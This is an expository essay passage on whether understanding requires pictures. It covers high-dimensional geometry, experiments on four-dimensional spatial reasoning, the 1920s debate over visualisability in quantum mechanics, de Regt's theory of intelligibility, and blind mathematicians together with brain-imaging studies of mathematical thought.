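In nine dimensions the central sphere touches the faces of the cube. In ten it sticks out through them, although it still touches the corner spheres without overlapping them. This seems absurd to most people at first, because in the drawing the corner circles enclose the middle one.

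A reader who has followed the steps knows that the result is true and can calculate the radius for any n. On the ability account, this is some understanding, but not very much. Anyone who relies on the drawing is likely to hesitate if asked whether the ten-dimensional sphere extends beyond the cube at its corners or in the middle of its faces. The corners are 2√10, or about 6.3, from the centre, which is much further than the sphere reaches. It extends beyond the cube in the middle of each face, as a low cap.

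It helps to divide the large cube into 2ⁿ small cubes of side 2, each containing one unit sphere. Each sphere touches the middle of every face of its small cube. The corners of the small cube are √n from its centre, which leaves a gap of √n − 1 between the sphere and each corner. All the small cubes share a corner at the centre of the large cube, and the central sphere fills the empty space there. It grows with the number of dimensions because the corners of each small cube get further from its centre, while the faces stay at a distance of 1.

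Someone who has taken this in can judge new cases without going back to the formula. They will expect a sphere to fill very little of its box in high dimensions, as the last column of the table confirms. They may not even be very surprised that the central sphere has a larger volume than the cube from 1,206 dimensions upwards. So they have an intuitive representation of the cube, although they still can't picture it. People who try to picture it often imagine a spiky ball, like a sea urchin. This misleads them in a new way, because a straight line between two corners of a cube stays inside the cube, while a line between the tips of two of the urchin's spikes passes outside the urchin.

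### Whether people can learn to find their way in four dimensions

Poincaré suggested that someone who devoted a lifetime to it might come to represent the fourth dimension. Psychologists have tested whether a few hours of practice is enough. In *Four-Dimensional Spatial Reasoning in Humans* (2008), Aflalo and Graziano gave five adults a computer game to play at home. The player moved along a corridor with three right-angled bends, one to the left or right, one up or down, and one in a fourth direction whose ends the researchers called "hot" and "cold". Redder objects lay further towards hot and bluer ones further towards cold. At the end of the corridor, the player turned to point at the hidden start, and the program displayed the error in degrees.

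Hot and cold were real directions in the simulated space, unlike the colours in Reichenbach's example. A player could rotate until a corridor that had led towards hot lay straight ahead.

Random pointing gives an average error of 90 degrees. A player with no grasp of the fourth dimension could do much better by using only three of the four stretches of corridor. Aflalo and Graziano simulated a player who did this perfectly, and its average error was 28 degrees. Four of the five people beat it. Their average errors in their last ten mazes were between 8 and 17 degrees, after 52 to 194 mazes and about 1.5 to 5.5 hours of play. The fifth person finished at 28 degrees, the same as the simulated player.

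Wang and Street (2013), in *What counts as the evidence for three-dimensional and four-dimensional spatial representations?*, propose an easier test, arguing that doing better than chance at a new shortcut or reasoning task is enough evidence of a spatial representation. The simulation matters because a player who ignores one dimension completely would pass that test in these mazes.

Aflalo and Graziano also argue that the players could not have tracked the fourth dimension separately as an extra quantity, since every turn swaps one direction for another. But according to *Perception, Cognition, and Action in Hyperspaces* (Ogmen, Shibata and Yazdanbakhsh, 2020), Frances Wang later pointed out that a person can solve the task by algebra. For example, suppose a player goes 5 units and turns left, goes 3 and turns up, goes 6 and turns hot, then goes 4 to the end. After the left turn, the previous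 corridor is on the player's left, and the later turns up and towards hot don't change that. The same holds for the other two bends, so the start is 5 units to the left, 3 up, 6 towards hot and 4 behind. The player only has to remember four lengths and three turns, and can then aim at the start by making one turn of each kind, judging each angle as if on a flat sheet of paper.

This works because every maze had exactly one bend of each kind. If a second left turn followed, the 5 units to the left would end up in front. The experiment therefore rules out the possibility that players ignored a dimension, but not that they kept a tally. Four of the five improved quickly, stayed at one level for a while and then improved again, in one case very abruptly. The second improvement could have come when they began to grasp the space or when they found a rule like this one. Aflalo and Graziano say they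 do not know what strategies the players used.

On the ability account, a player who keeps a tally and points correctly has learned something about four-dimensional space. This knowledge would not be an intuition, though, as long as the player has to work through the steps.

Ogmen and colleagues review several later experiments that used other tasks. In 2009 Michael Ambinder, Wang and others showed four adults the four-dimensional counterpart of a tetrahedron in virtual reality, one three-dimensional slice after another. The participants judged the distance between two corners, or an angle. Their answers rose and fell with the correct values, which accounted for between 29 and 81 per cent of the variation in the answers, depending on the person and the task. The participants were never told whether they were right, so they are unlikely to have learned a trick by trial and error. But a person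 can estimate a distance in four dimensions by imagining a flat right-angled triangle, because the distance is the triangle's long side. For example, if two corners are 3 units apart in ordinary space and 4 units apart in the fourth dimension, the distance between them is 5.

In 2014, Wang therefore asked three adults to judge the hypervolume, the four-dimensional counterpart of volume, of rotating objects. Their judgements also followed the correct values, though Andrew Frank questioned whether even this task requires a four-dimensional representation. Takanobu Miwa and colleagues (2018) let 12 people handle a four-dimensional cube for up to three hours and then asked them to travel between points around it. Eight reached at least 70 per cent of the points, three did badly and one dropped out. Seven also did well when asked, for example, which colour was on the side opposite the green one.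 They may have answered by elimination, since nobody can see two opposite sides of a solid at once.

He, Nguyen, Ogmen and colleagues (2023), in *Perception of rigidity in three- and four-dimensional spaces*, tested whether people can judge by eye if a four-dimensional object is rigid. Six students, one of them an author of the study, saw two moving wire frames and had three seconds to say which was rigid and which was changing shape. A rigid four-dimensional cube seems to bend as it turns, because the viewer sees only its three-dimensional shadow. The researchers excluded one student, who did little better than guess. The other five judged four-dimensional cubes about as accurately as ordinary ones, and when they could move their heads they were right at least 90 per cent of the time. They had little time for algebra, but they might still have picked whichever frame wobbled less, and a sample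 of five is too small to show that the two kinds of cube are equally easy to judge. The researchers call the result "3 1/2 D perception" because they found no sign that anyone had a full experience of four-dimensional space.

Knowing the theory seems to help people who work with four-dimensional objects. *Expertise and Experience in VR-supported learning* (Collins, Regenbrecht and Langlotz, 2021) describes a study modelled on the story of Mary and the red rose. In it, 70 people, some with a mathematical education and some without, worked with four-dimensional cubes in virtual reality. Both groups came to understand the cubes better, but the mathematically educated group improved more. If they had already learned everything from the theory, they should have improved less.

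In *4D Exploring System for Intuitive Understanding of 4D Space*, Igarashi and Sawada (2023) asked ten students with no knowledge of the subject to complete three four-dimensional mazes in a row, each in under a minute. All ten succeeded, after practising for between about three minutes and nearly an hour. When asked afterwards, all ten said they did not feel that they understood four-dimensional space. They may well have been right, since each maze was a single chain of five rooms, and the main difficulty was noticing when the next room lay in the fourth direction and finding the hand movement that turned towards it.

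## Quantum mechanics without pictures

People who fail to picture a fourth dimension at least know they are trying to picture a space like ours with one more direction. In the 1920s, physicists learned to calculate the behaviour of atoms very accurately but could not agree whether there was anything inside the atom to picture. They argued about *Anschaulichkeit*, a German word that can mean visualisability or, more loosely, intelligibility.

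### Heisenberg's tables and Schrödinger's waves

In Niels Bohr's 1913 model, the electron in a hydrogen atom circles the nucleus on one of a fixed set of orbits. The atom gives off light when the electron jumps from one orbit to another, and the colour of the light depends on both orbits. The model was easy to draw, but it failed for larger atoms, and nobody had ever observed an orbit.

In 1925 Werner Heisenberg gave up the orbits. He kept only quantities that physicists could measure, chiefly the frequencies and intensities of the light. Each of these belongs to a pair of states, so they fit into a table with a row for the state before the jump and a column for the state after it. Max Born and Pascual Jordan recognised such tables as matrices, which mathematicians already knew how to multiply. In the theory they built with Heisenberg, matrix mechanics, an electron has no path. It has one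 table for its position, q, and another for its momentum, p, and the order in which one multiplies them matters:

pq − qp = h/2πi

Here h is Planck's constant, a tiny number that sets the scale of quantum effects.

Few physicists outside Heisenberg's circle took up matrix mechanics. *Uncertainty from Heisenberg to Today* (Werner and Farrelly, 2019) points out that physicists then knew a lot about wave equations, from studying fluids and electromagnetism, but very little about matrices. Even the spectrum of hydrogen, the simplest atom, was extremely hard to derive with matrix mechanics.

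Erwin Schrödinger's wave mechanics, published in early 1926, described the electron by a wave and made the hydrogen spectrum quite easy to derive. A violin string fixed at both ends can vibrate only in a whole number of half-waves, so it produces only certain notes. Similarly, an electron wave held in place by a nucleus can vibrate only in certain patterns, each with its own energy.

Schrödinger thought his theory had a philosophical advantage too. He wrote that it would be "a complete surrender" if events in the atom did not fit into space and time, because human thought is bound to that framework and people cannot understand anything outside it. Kuby (2016), in *Feyerabend's 'The concept of intelligibility in modern physics' (1948)*, separates two arguments in Schrödinger's writings. The practical argument is that theories people can visualise help them solve problems. The other is that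 people cannot understand what they cannot visualise. Schrödinger's success with hydrogen supports only the practical argument.

Wolfgang Pauli replied that understanding matrix mechanics was just a question of getting used to it. But Heisenberg had reason to worry. Wilhelm Wien, the Munich professor who had nearly failed him in his doctoral examination, told him that Schrödinger's work would soon replace his "atomic mysticism".

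The two theories turned out to be the same theory in different notation. In wave mechanics, q is an instruction to multiply the wave by q, and p is an instruction to take the wave's slope and multiply it by h/2πi. We can see how the order matters by using q² as the wave and leaving out the factor h/2πi at first. No real electron has this wave, but the sums are easy. Multiplying by q first gives q³, whose slope is 3q². Taking the slope first gives 2q, and multiplying that by q gives 2q². The difference is q², the wave we started with. With the factor restored, pq − qp multiplies the wave by h/2πi, which is the rule for Heisenberg's tables. Physicists can also calculate every entry in the tables from a pair of Schrödinger's waves. Schrödinger, Pauli and Carl Eckart each worked out parts of this between March and June 1926. Jordan and Paul Dirac completed the proof in December, according to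 the Heisenberg-Gesellschaft's *The Development of Quantum Mechanics 1925–1927*.

No experiment could decide between wave mechanics and matrix mechanics, but most physicists could solve problems with waves that they could not solve with matrices. Similarly, the two proofs about sums of squares establish the same theorem, but a reader can do much more with one than with the other.

### Why the wave is not in ordinary space

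Physicists kept Schrödinger's equation but not his hope of picturing the atom. For a single electron, the wave has a value at each point of ordinary space, like the temperature in a room. A helium atom has two electrons, but the equation describes them with a single wave, which has a value for each *pair* of positions, one position for each electron. Each position takes three numbers to specify, so the wave occupies a space of six dimensions. For n particles the space has 3n dimensions, so the six electrons of a carbon atom need eighteen.

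Physicists cannot avoid this by splitting the wave into one wave per particle. Imagine two particles and two boxes. According to an interpretation that Born proposed in June 1926, the square of the wave's value gives the probability of finding the particles in that arrangement. Here are two possible cases:

| | Both left | First left, second right | First right, second left | Both right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
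| Case A | 1/2 | 0 | 0 | 1/2 |
| Case B | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |

In both cases each particle, taken alone, has an even chance of being in either box, so separate waves for the two particles would look the same in both. But the particles always turn up together in case A and never do in case B. Only a wave over pairs of positions contains this information.

The values of the wave can be negative as well as positive, and they can cancel each other out, which changes where particles turn up later. Without this effect, we could take the table to mean that each particle is in a definite box and that we merely don't know which. We can be ignorant in this way about which glove of a pair is in which of two parcels without supposing that anything six-dimensional exists, but our ignorance doesn't change where the gloves turn up.

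At the Solvay conference in Brussels in October 1927, Schrödinger told the leading quantum physicists that the many-dimensional wave was a mathematical way of describing events in ordinary space, and he asked what the system really looks like in three dimensions. His answer, which he admitted was perhaps a bit naive, was that each system fills all of space continuously, more densely in some places than in others (proceedings translated in Bacciagaluppi and Valentini, *Quantum Theory at the Crossroads*).

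Schrödinger had also hoped that a particle was a small bundle of waves. In June 1926 Hendrik Lorentz sent him a calculation showing that a bundle on a large hydrogen orbit would spread out. For a free electron, a bundle that started as wide as an atom would be more than half a metre across after a millionth of a second. Yet electrons leave thin tracks in a cloud chamber, a box of vapour in which droplets form along a particle's path. At the conference Schrödinger conceded that one could not take the bundles literally.

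### Heisenberg changes the standard

In the paper that introduced the uncertainty principle, Heisenberg (1927) answered the charge that his theory was impossible to visualise. Translators have struggled with the word *anschaulich* in the paper's title. English versions of the title include *The Actual Content of Quantum Theoretical Kinematics and Mechanics*, *The Physical Content of Quantum Kinematics and Mechanics* and *On the Imaginable Content of Quantum Theoretical Kinematics and Mechanics*.

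Heisenberg's paper opens by saying that we understand a theory *anschaulich* if we can imagine its experimental consequences qualitatively in all simple cases, and have seen that applying it never leads to a contradiction. His example is Einstein's finite three-dimensional space, whose consequences we can imagine even though it contradicts our habits. Helmholtz had argued much the same about curved worlds.

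The definition does not mention pictures, and the main result of the paper limits the use of them. To see where an electron is, someone has to shine light on it. The shorter the wavelength, the more precise the position, but short-wavelength light also gives the electron a bigger kick, which changes its momentum. If q₁ is the imprecision in position and p₁ the imprecision in momentum, then roughly

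p₁q₁ ~ h.

To follow the electron round its orbit in a hydrogen atom, a physicist would need light with a wavelength much shorter than the atom's width, which is about a ten-millionth of a millimetre. Even light with a wavelength equal to that width can give the electron some forty times the energy needed to knock it out of the atom. The physicist could observe only one point of the orbit, so Heisenberg concludes that it makes no sense to speak of the orbit.

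Werner and Farrelly identify a puzzle that the uncertainty relation solves. Heisenberg had denied that electrons in atoms have paths, yet electrons leave visible tracks in a cloud chamber. But a droplet in the chamber is thousands of times wider than an atom. Locating an electron to within a thousandth of a millimetre need disturb its speed by only about a hundred metres a second, which is negligible for an electron moving at a good fraction of the speed of light. A person who has absorbed the relation can tell, without detailed calculation, when it is safe to imagine a path.

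By the end of the paper, Heisenberg claims that nobody needs to regard quantum mechanics as abstract anymore. In a footnote he recalls that Schrödinger had called it "frightening, even repulsive", and adds that the popular appeal of wave mechanics had misled physicists on questions of principle. Werner and Farrelly doubt that he convinced his critics. They note that he gets his result partly by switching between two meanings of a word, and that his microscope argument mixes old physics with new. Bohr also found a mistake in the microscope argument, which Heisenberg acknowledged in a note added to the proofs.

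In 1927 Heisenberg offered an intuitive representation of quantum mechanics rather than a picture. His standard was whether people could guess what a theory implied without working everything out. Schrödinger could fairly complain that he had asked for a picture and Heisenberg had met a different standard. But a theory can fail Heisenberg's standard too, and matrix mechanics probably did in 1925, when few people could guess what its tables implied without doing the full calculation.

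### Feyerabend on pictures and progress

In 1948 a group of students and philosophers in Vienna met to discuss an article by Schrödinger on the scientific view of the world. Paul Feyerabend, a 24-year-old physics student who later became a famous critic of the idea of scientific method, replied with a short essay, *The Concept of Intelligibility in Modern Physics*. It was his first publication and was lost until a copy turned up in an Austrian archive.

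According to Kuby, Feyerabend separates the everyday meaning of *Anschaulichkeit* into a conceptual and a visual part, so that a theory can be intelligible even if nobody can visualise it. Heisenberg had done something similar, but Feyerabend keeps the visual meaning too, and accepts that it has been important in the history of physics. He then argues from history that what people find *anschaulich* depends on the science of their time, and that physics has sometimes advanced only because physicists gave it up. On this view, familiar pictures stop people from adjusting their ideas to new facts.

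Other physicists had said similar things. Max von Laue wrote in 1934 that a theory which forces people to change their view of the world nearly always seems *unanschaulich* at first, and gave Copernicus, Faraday and Maxwell as examples. The standard for understanding had shifted before, and quantum theory did not meet the older standard either. De Regt, Leonelli and Eigner recall in *Focusing on Scientific Understanding* that Lord Kelvin's nineteenth-century test of whether we understand something in physics was "Can we make a mechanical model of it?"

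The history supports Feyerabend's claim that pictures can get in the way, but it gives less support to the idea that people will find any theory easy to picture once they get used to it. Children now make models of Copernicus's solar system at school, and iron filings round a magnet show them the shape of its field. Physicists have had a century to get used to quantum mechanics, and students learn about matrices in their first year, yet nobody can draw the wave of a carbon atom. Pauli was right that physicists would learn to use the theory with ease, but they did so without learning to picture what it describes.

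### De Regt's theory of intelligibility

Henk de Regt built a general theory of scientific understanding on this episode. In *Spacetime visualisation and the intelligibility of physical theories*, he based his idea of intelligibility on Heisenberg's new meaning of *Anschaulichkeit*. He and Dennis Dieks developed the idea in *A Contextual Approach to Scientific Understanding* (2003), and de Regt gave it its fullest form in the book *Understanding Scientific Understanding* (2017).

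The theory is a version of the ability account. *A Precipice Below Which Lies Absurdity?* (De Haro and de Regt 2018) gives the example of a student who correctly names the greenhouse effect as the cause of global warming but may not be able to see what follows from this in particular cases.

Scientists also need skill because the equations of quantum mechanics do not by themselves describe a hydrogen atom. A physicist has to build a model of the atom, deciding what to simplify and what to leave out. For instance, treating the nucleus as a fixed point introduces little error. No set of rules covers all such decisions, so physicists learn to make them through training and practice.

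De Regt's theory has three parts:

- Scientists understand a phenomenon if, and only if, there is an explanation of it that rests on an intelligible theory, fits the observations and does not contradict itself.
- Intelligibility is the value that scientists give to those qualities of a theory that make it easier to use.
- A theory is intelligible to scientists in a given context if they can recognise its characteristic consequences qualitatively, "without performing exact calculations".

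The size of an atom shows how de Regt's test works. By the physics of 1900, an electron circling a nucleus should give off light, lose energy and spiral inwards almost at once. Heisenberg's relation explains why it doesn't. Confining the electron to half the distance from the nucleus doubles the spread in its momentum. Its energy of motion depends on the square of the momentum, so that energy quadruples, while the energy released by moving closer to the nucleus only doubles. Below a certain size, further squeezing takes more energy than it releases, so the atom doesn't collapse. Anyone who can reason like this passes the test for this part of quantum mechanics, and needs no picture of where the electron goes to do so.

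Whether a theory is intelligible depends on the scientists who use it as well as on the theory itself. Wave mechanics suited most physicists' skills in 1926, but matrix mechanics did not. The two are equivalent, so de Regt's definitions must allow that scientists may find a theory intelligible in one form but not in another.

Reviewers found gaps in de Regt's account. Reviewing *Understanding Scientific Understanding* (2017) in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, Kareem Khalifa objects that just-so stories, made up afterwards to fit the facts, could satisfy de Regt's conditions for understanding a phenomenon. De Regt can answer that such a story rarely rests on a theory that people can use to explain anything else. But Khalifa also points out that de Regt never makes clear what it takes for an explanation to rest on a theory, so this answer is incomplete. In *Understanding, explanation, and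 intelligibility*, Lawler argues that recognising a theory's consequences is a sign that the theory is intelligible, not what its intelligibility consists in. Lawler adds that de Regt offers this test only as a sufficient condition, so failing it doesn't show that a theory is unintelligible. Both points seem right, but neither weakens the test much. Passing a driving test also shows that a person can drive, even though being able to drive doesn't consist in passing the test.

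### Spin and Feynman diagrams

De Regt draws the same conclusion from two more episodes. One is the discovery of electron spin, which he examines in *Visualizability and Intelligibility*, a chapter of the book. In 1925 Pauli found that he could make sense of how electrons arrange themselves in atoms if he gave each one an extra number with only two possible values. He did not believe the number represented anything that could be pictured. Later that year George Uhlenbeck and Samuel Goudsmit suggested that the electron is a little ball which spins one way or the other. This can't be literally true, because the surface of a ball of the size physicists then had in mind would have to move at more than a hundred times the speed of light. But the picture led them to a real property of the electron, which physicists still call "spin" even though they no longer think of the electron as a spinning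 ball.

Richard Feynman's diagrams came two decades later, in the theory of how light and electrons interact. The simplest diagram of two electrons repelling each other has two lines for the electrons and a wavy line between them for a photon, a particle of light. Each line and each corner stands for a factor in a formula, and every extra pair of corners makes a diagram's contribution roughly 137 times smaller. Someone who knows this can see at a glance which diagrams matter most, as de Regt's test requires.

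The lines in a Feynman diagram look like the paths of particles, and when Feynman presented his approach at a 1948 conference in Pennsylvania, Bohr reminded him of the uncertainty principle. The historian David Kaiser explains in *Richard Feynman's Diagrams*, in American Scientist, that the events could happen in a different order from the one drawn, and that a calculation has to include all the orders equally. Freeman Dyson, who wrote the rules that let others use the diagrams, regarded them only as aids to calculation, but Feynman thought they showed something of what really happens.

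*Understanding Particle Interactions with Feynman Diagrams* (Weingarten, 2025) reports that most philosophers of physics deny that a single Feynman diagram can represent a physical process, although physicists often use one this way when they are not calculating. *Interpreting Feynman Diagrams as Visual Models* (Wüthrich, 2012) defends a view closer to the physicists' practice. Even if Wüthrich is right, a diagram resembles a collision no more than a map of the London Underground resembles the tunnels. Passengers can plan journeys with the map because it shows which stations connect, so it gives them an intuitive representation of the network without showing what it looks like.

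De Regt treats Feynman diagrams as tools for making a theory intelligible. Forgione (2024), in *Feynman diagrams*, objects that this gets the order of events wrong, because Feynman started by visualising the phenomena rather than by looking for a convenient way to use an existing theory. In an interview Feynman described his visualising as "a half-assed kind of vague, mixed with symbols", and said that on some problems he had to develop the picture before he could find the mathematics. This is a good account of how Feynman worked, but de Regt's claim is mainly about what the diagrams did for everyone else.

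The history clearly shows that visualising is useful. Physicists made faster progress with waves, spinning balls and diagrams than without them. The evidence that it isn't necessary is weaker, but some comes from Feynman's own field. Julian Schwinger and Sin-Itiro Tomonaga had worked out the same theory abstractly, without diagrams, and Dyson proved their methods equivalent to Feynman's. De Haro and de Regt call visualisation a "contingently dominant" tool, one that most scientists prefer but could replace. Schwinger and Tomonaga presumably had some mental images while they worked, so their example doesn't show that a person could do physics with none.

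### Whether anybody understands quantum mechanics

In a 1964 lecture, Feynman said, "I think I can safely say that nobody understands quantum mechanics." Physicists have repeated the remark ever since, which poses a difficulty for a theory of understanding that treats quantum mechanics as a success.

De Regt, in reply, takes Feynman to mean that even experts have trouble seeing how one can understand the world if quantum mechanics is true. He argues that Feynman can't have meant that experts are like students who fail their first exam on the subject. Feynman's textbook supports this reading. He wrote there that "even the experts do not understand it the way they would like to", and thought this reasonable because human experience and intuition concern large objects.

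Luo (2023), in *Understanding and Interpretations of Quantum Mechanics*, argues that the reply fails by de Regt's own standard. Wave mechanics is intelligible and consistent, it fits the observations, and physicists use it to explain many phenomena. By that standard, they understand both the theory and the phenomena, so there is no lack of understanding for Feynman to have been describing. It also becomes hard to see the point of the rival interpretations of quantum mechanics, which physicists and philosophers have spent decades working on.

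Luo considers several ways to avoid this problem and finds none of them plausible. One is that physicists have come to understand the theory only since Feynman's time, but its basic concepts have not changed, and people already understood lasers and nuclear power stations fifty years ago. Another is that physicists understood it all along and needed a philosopher to tell them so, but then the interpretations still have no purpose.

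De Haro and de Regt had already distinguished a bare theory, which is a set of equations, from an interpreted theory, which also connects the equations with the world. Only an interpreted theory can predict or explain anything, so interpretation is part of making a theory intelligible. This doesn't fully answer Luo, because Born's rule, that the square of the wave gives a probability, is enough interpretation for designing a laser. The people who argue about interpretations all accept that rule in practice and want something more.

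Many of them want to know what happens in a measurement. Suppose the wave of an atom has two parts, one in which the atom has decayed and one in which it has not. A detector will click if the atom decays. If Schrödinger's equation applies to the detector too, the combined wave of atom and detector also has two parts, one with a click and one without. But physicists always either hear a click or don't. Textbooks therefore add a second rule that after a measurement, physicists keep only the part of the wave that matches the result. They do not specify exactly what counts as a measurement, or explain why an ordinary physical process should need its own rule.

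Physicists have developed several answers in detail. At the 1927 Solvay conference, Louis de Broglie proposed that particles always have definite positions and that the wave guides them. In 1957 Hugh Everett proposed that neither part of the wave disappears, so one version of the physicist hears the click and another doesn't. Others have changed Schrödinger's equation so that waves collapse by themselves at random. At the Solvay conference, Born and Heisenberg declared the basic assumptions of quantum mechanics final, and for decades most physicists thought Heisenberg and Bohr had settled the matter. Bacciagaluppi and Valentini wrote in 2006 that the interpretation was as controversial as it had been in 1927, and Luo still found no agreement in 2023.

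If electrons pass one at a time through a screen with two slits, the marks they make on a detector behind it gradually build up into stripes. In de Broglie's theory, each electron goes through one slit while its wave goes through both, and anyone with a computer can draw the electrons' paths. The drawings are easy to understand, but physicists disagree about whether the paths exist. More pictures would not end this dispute, because they seem to lack an agreed account of what the world is like if quantum mechanics is true.

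Some physicists deny that they lack anything. Heisenberg wrote in 1927 that it was "fruitless and pointless" to speculate about a real world hidden behind the statistics, since physics only has to describe how observations are related. In 2000 Christopher Fuchs and Asher Peres argued that quantum theory needs no interpretation. If they are right, Luo's puzzle disappears and Feynman was wrong. But whether physics should describe more than observations is part of the dispute.

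De Regt's theory cannot settle the question, because de Regt (2015), *Scientific understanding*, holds that the crucial condition for understanding is that a theory is intelligible, not that it is true. Followers of Bohr, de Broglie and Everett can all give the same short explanation of why atoms do not collapse, and all predict the same stripes in the double-slit experiment. By de Regt's test they understand quantum mechanics equally well, although at most one of the three groups is right about what the electron does on the way to the screen.

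## Mathematicians who are blind or have no mental images

Schwinger and Tomonaga worked without diagrams, but both could see. Blind mathematicians and people who cannot form mental images are a better test of whether anyone needs pictures to understand mathematics. A surprising number of blind mathematicians have worked in geometry.

### Turning a sphere inside out

The French mathematician Bernard Morin was completely blind by the age of six, and he became famous for showing how to turn a sphere inside out. M-Phi's *What is it like to be a blind mathematician?* (2011) explains that the surface may pass through itself but may not be punctured, ripped, creased or pinched. Pushing the top and bottom through each other doesn't work, because this leaves a loop round the middle that tightens into a crease.

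A circle in a plane can't be turned inside out in this way. If the outside of the circle is painted red and you walk round it with the red side on your right, you go anticlockwise and turn left through a total of 360 degrees. If the circle were inside out, the red side would face the centre, and keeping it on your right would take you clockwise, turning right through 360 degrees. On any smooth closed curve, the total is a whole number of full turns. Bending the curve gradually can't make that total jump from one whole number to another, so one full turn to the left can never become one to the right.

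Stephen Smale proved in the late 1950s that a sphere can be turned inside out. Most people would expect this to be impossible, and his supervisor, Raoul Bott, told him that he was obviously wrong. Smale's proof was abstract and, according to *The World of Blind Mathematicians* in *Notices of the AMS*, seemed too complicated to use for constructing an actual example. Mathematicians could check that the task was possible without any idea what the sphere would look like halfway through.

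Arnold Shapiro found an explicit method in the early 1960s but never published it. He explained it to Morin, who was already developing similar ideas, and the physicist Marcel Froissart suggested a key simplification. Morin presented a complete method in 1967. He made clay models of the intermediate stages by touch, which helped a sighted colleague draw them on the blackboard. Charles Pugh copied the models in chicken wire, and Nelson Max used measurements of the wire to make a computer-animated film in 1976. Morin had devised two versions of the method and wasn't sure which the film showed. He recalled that he asked colleagues who had seen it, but nobody could answer.

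Morin thought there were two kinds of mathematical imagination. The "time-like" kind goes through a series of steps, as in a long calculation, and he had never been good at it. The "space-like" kind takes in information all at once. Sighted people tend to see only the outside of an object, but Morin had learned to think about the outside and the inside together and to pass from one "room" to another. He thought this ability came from touch, since people act on objects with their hands, not their eyes. After handling a model for a couple of hours, he could remember its shape for years.

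A colleague checking Morin's thesis had to do a long calculation to find whether a quantity was positive or negative. When he asked how Morin had worked it out, Morin said he didn't know, and that he had done it "by feeling the weight of the thing, by pondering it". This feeling is an intuitive representation, because it let Morin judge the sign without working through the steps.

Morin regarded his blindness as an advantage when working out how to turn a sphere inside out. But he had vivid visual memories from early childhood, including ones of a kaleidoscope and a landscape painting. A clay model also resembles a surface at least as closely as a drawing does. His work shows that a person can represent a complicated surface without ever having seen it, but he may still have needed some likeness of it.

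### Other blind mathematicians

Louis Antoine is a stronger example, because he proved something about a surface that he could not picture. He lost his sight at 29, in the First World War, and took up topology after the mathematician Henri Lebesgue suggested it. In a plane, one can turn any closed curve that doesn't cross itself into a circle by stretching and bending the whole plane. Antoine tried to prove that the same holds for distorted spheres in space, but eventually realised that it doesn't.

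Antoine's counterexample starts with a solid ring. He replaces it with a chain of smaller linked rings that runs round inside it, then replaces each of those with a chain of still smaller rings, and continues without end. Only separate points remain. Yet if a loop of string passes through the hole of the original ring and back round the outside, nobody can pull it free without touching one of these points. Antoine proved that a distorted sphere can pass through all of them, and that no stretching of space will then make it round. Morin once asked him what the sphere looked like, and Antoine said he could not visualise it.

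Emmanuel Giroux, a geometer blind since age eleven, told Notices of the AMS that pictures are a way of representing mathematical objects but not of thinking about them. He also said that blind mathematicians choose geometry partly because long calculations are hard to keep track of in Braille, while geometrical information is concentrated enough to keep in mind. Lawrence Baggett, blind since age five, works in analysis and says he has never been very good at geometry. He doesn't blame his blindness, and doubts that sight helps anyone picture a sphere in four dimensions.

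All these mathematicians had been able to see as children. Nicholas Saunderson, who held Newton's chair at Cambridge in the eighteenth century, lost his sight in his first year and can hardly have remembered seeing anything. He calculated by touch on a board he designed. Denis Diderot reported in 1749 that Saunderson gave successful lectures on light and colour.

### What sighted mathematicians told Hadamard

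The French mathematician Jacques Hadamard asked colleagues in America how they thought while they worked, and published their answers in *The Psychology of Invention in the Mathematical Field* (1945). Nearly all said they avoided words and precise symbols, and most used vague images. Albert Einstein wrote in a letter to Hadamard that he thought with "certain signs and more or less clear images" that he could combine at will, and that were "of visual and muscular type". *On the role of visual experience in mathematical development* (Amalric, Denghien and Dehaene, 2018) quotes the letter as an example of the view that mathematics grows out of visual thinking.

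Hadamard's account of his own images shows how little they need to resemble the mathematics. He used Euclid's proof that there is always another prime number. To find a prime above 11, multiply the primes up to 11 and add 1:

2 × 3 × 5 × 7 × 11 + 1 = 2,311

Dividing 2,311 by 2, 3, 5, 7 or 11 leaves a remainder of 1, so 2,311 is either prime or has a prime factor larger than 11. As Hadamard went through the argument, he saw a confused mass for the primes up to 11, then a point some distance away for their product, and then a second point just beyond the first. Finally he saw a place between the mass and the first point, where the new prime would be.

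The last image is wrong for this example, because 2,311 is itself prime and so belongs at the second point. If the list goes up to 13, the result is 30,031, which is 59 × 509, and the image fits. The mismatch didn't matter to Hadamard, who said he needed the images to keep all the parts of the argument together in his mind. They helped him with the third obstacle to understanding, the difficulty of taking in an argument as a whole.

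Hadamard's survey was informal, and he had only people's own descriptions of their thinking to go on.

### What brain scans add

In *Origins of the brain networks for advanced mathematics in expert mathematicians*, Amalric and Dehaene (2016) scanned 15 professional mathematicians and 15 people of equal academic standing. Dehaene (2017) describes the second group in lecture slides as specialists in the humanities and social sciences. Each person listened to a statement, had four seconds to think about it, and pressed a button to say if it was true, false or meaningless. Some statements came from algebra, analysis, geometry or topology, such as "A finite left-invariant measure over a compact group is bi-invariant." Others were about history or nature, such as the claim that debtors in ancient Greece became slaves.

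The mathematicians got 63 per cent of the mathematical statements right and 65 per cent of those on history and nature. The non-mathematicians got 64 per cent right on history and nature but only 37 per cent on mathematics, where guessing would give 33 per cent.

When the mathematicians thought about mathematics, activity rose in three main areas on both sides of the brain: the intraparietal sulcus (a groove towards the back of the top of the head), the lower part of the temporal lobe, and parts of the frontal lobe. These areas also become more active when people do simple sums or look at numerals. The areas that handle language played almost no part, which fits Einstein's remark that words did not seem to enter into his thinking. Easy mathematical statements produced more activity in the three areas than hard statements about history and nature, so difficulty doesn't explain the result.

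All four branches of mathematics activated the same brain areas. Geometry and algebra might have been expected to activate different ones if geometry depended on pictures and algebra only on signs. Geometry did produce slightly more activity in a few places, as did statements the mathematicians found easy to visualise.

Fifteen people per group are enough to detect a large difference between mathematicians and others, but could easily miss small differences between algebra and geometry. A scan also shows where brain activity rises, not what the person is thinking, and the intraparietal sulcus is involved in many other tasks, including moving the eyes and hands. Judging a sentence in four seconds is also very different from understanding a proof. The neuroscientist Daniel Ansari pointed out in Scientific American's *How Does a Mathematician's Brain Differ from That of a Mere Mortal?* that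 nobody yet knows whether advanced training changes how people do arithmetic or whether arithmetic lays the foundation for advanced mathematics.

Amalric and colleagues repeated the experiment with three blind mathematicians and added a second experiment with simpler statements, such as that any equilateral triangle can be divided into two right-angled triangles.

| | Lost sight | Advanced statements correct | Simple geometry correct |
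|---|---|---|---|
| A | between ages 3 and 10 | 67% | 100% |
| B | at age 11 | 79% | 88% |
| C | blind from birth | 44% | 83% |
| Sighted mathematicians | | 63% | 80% |

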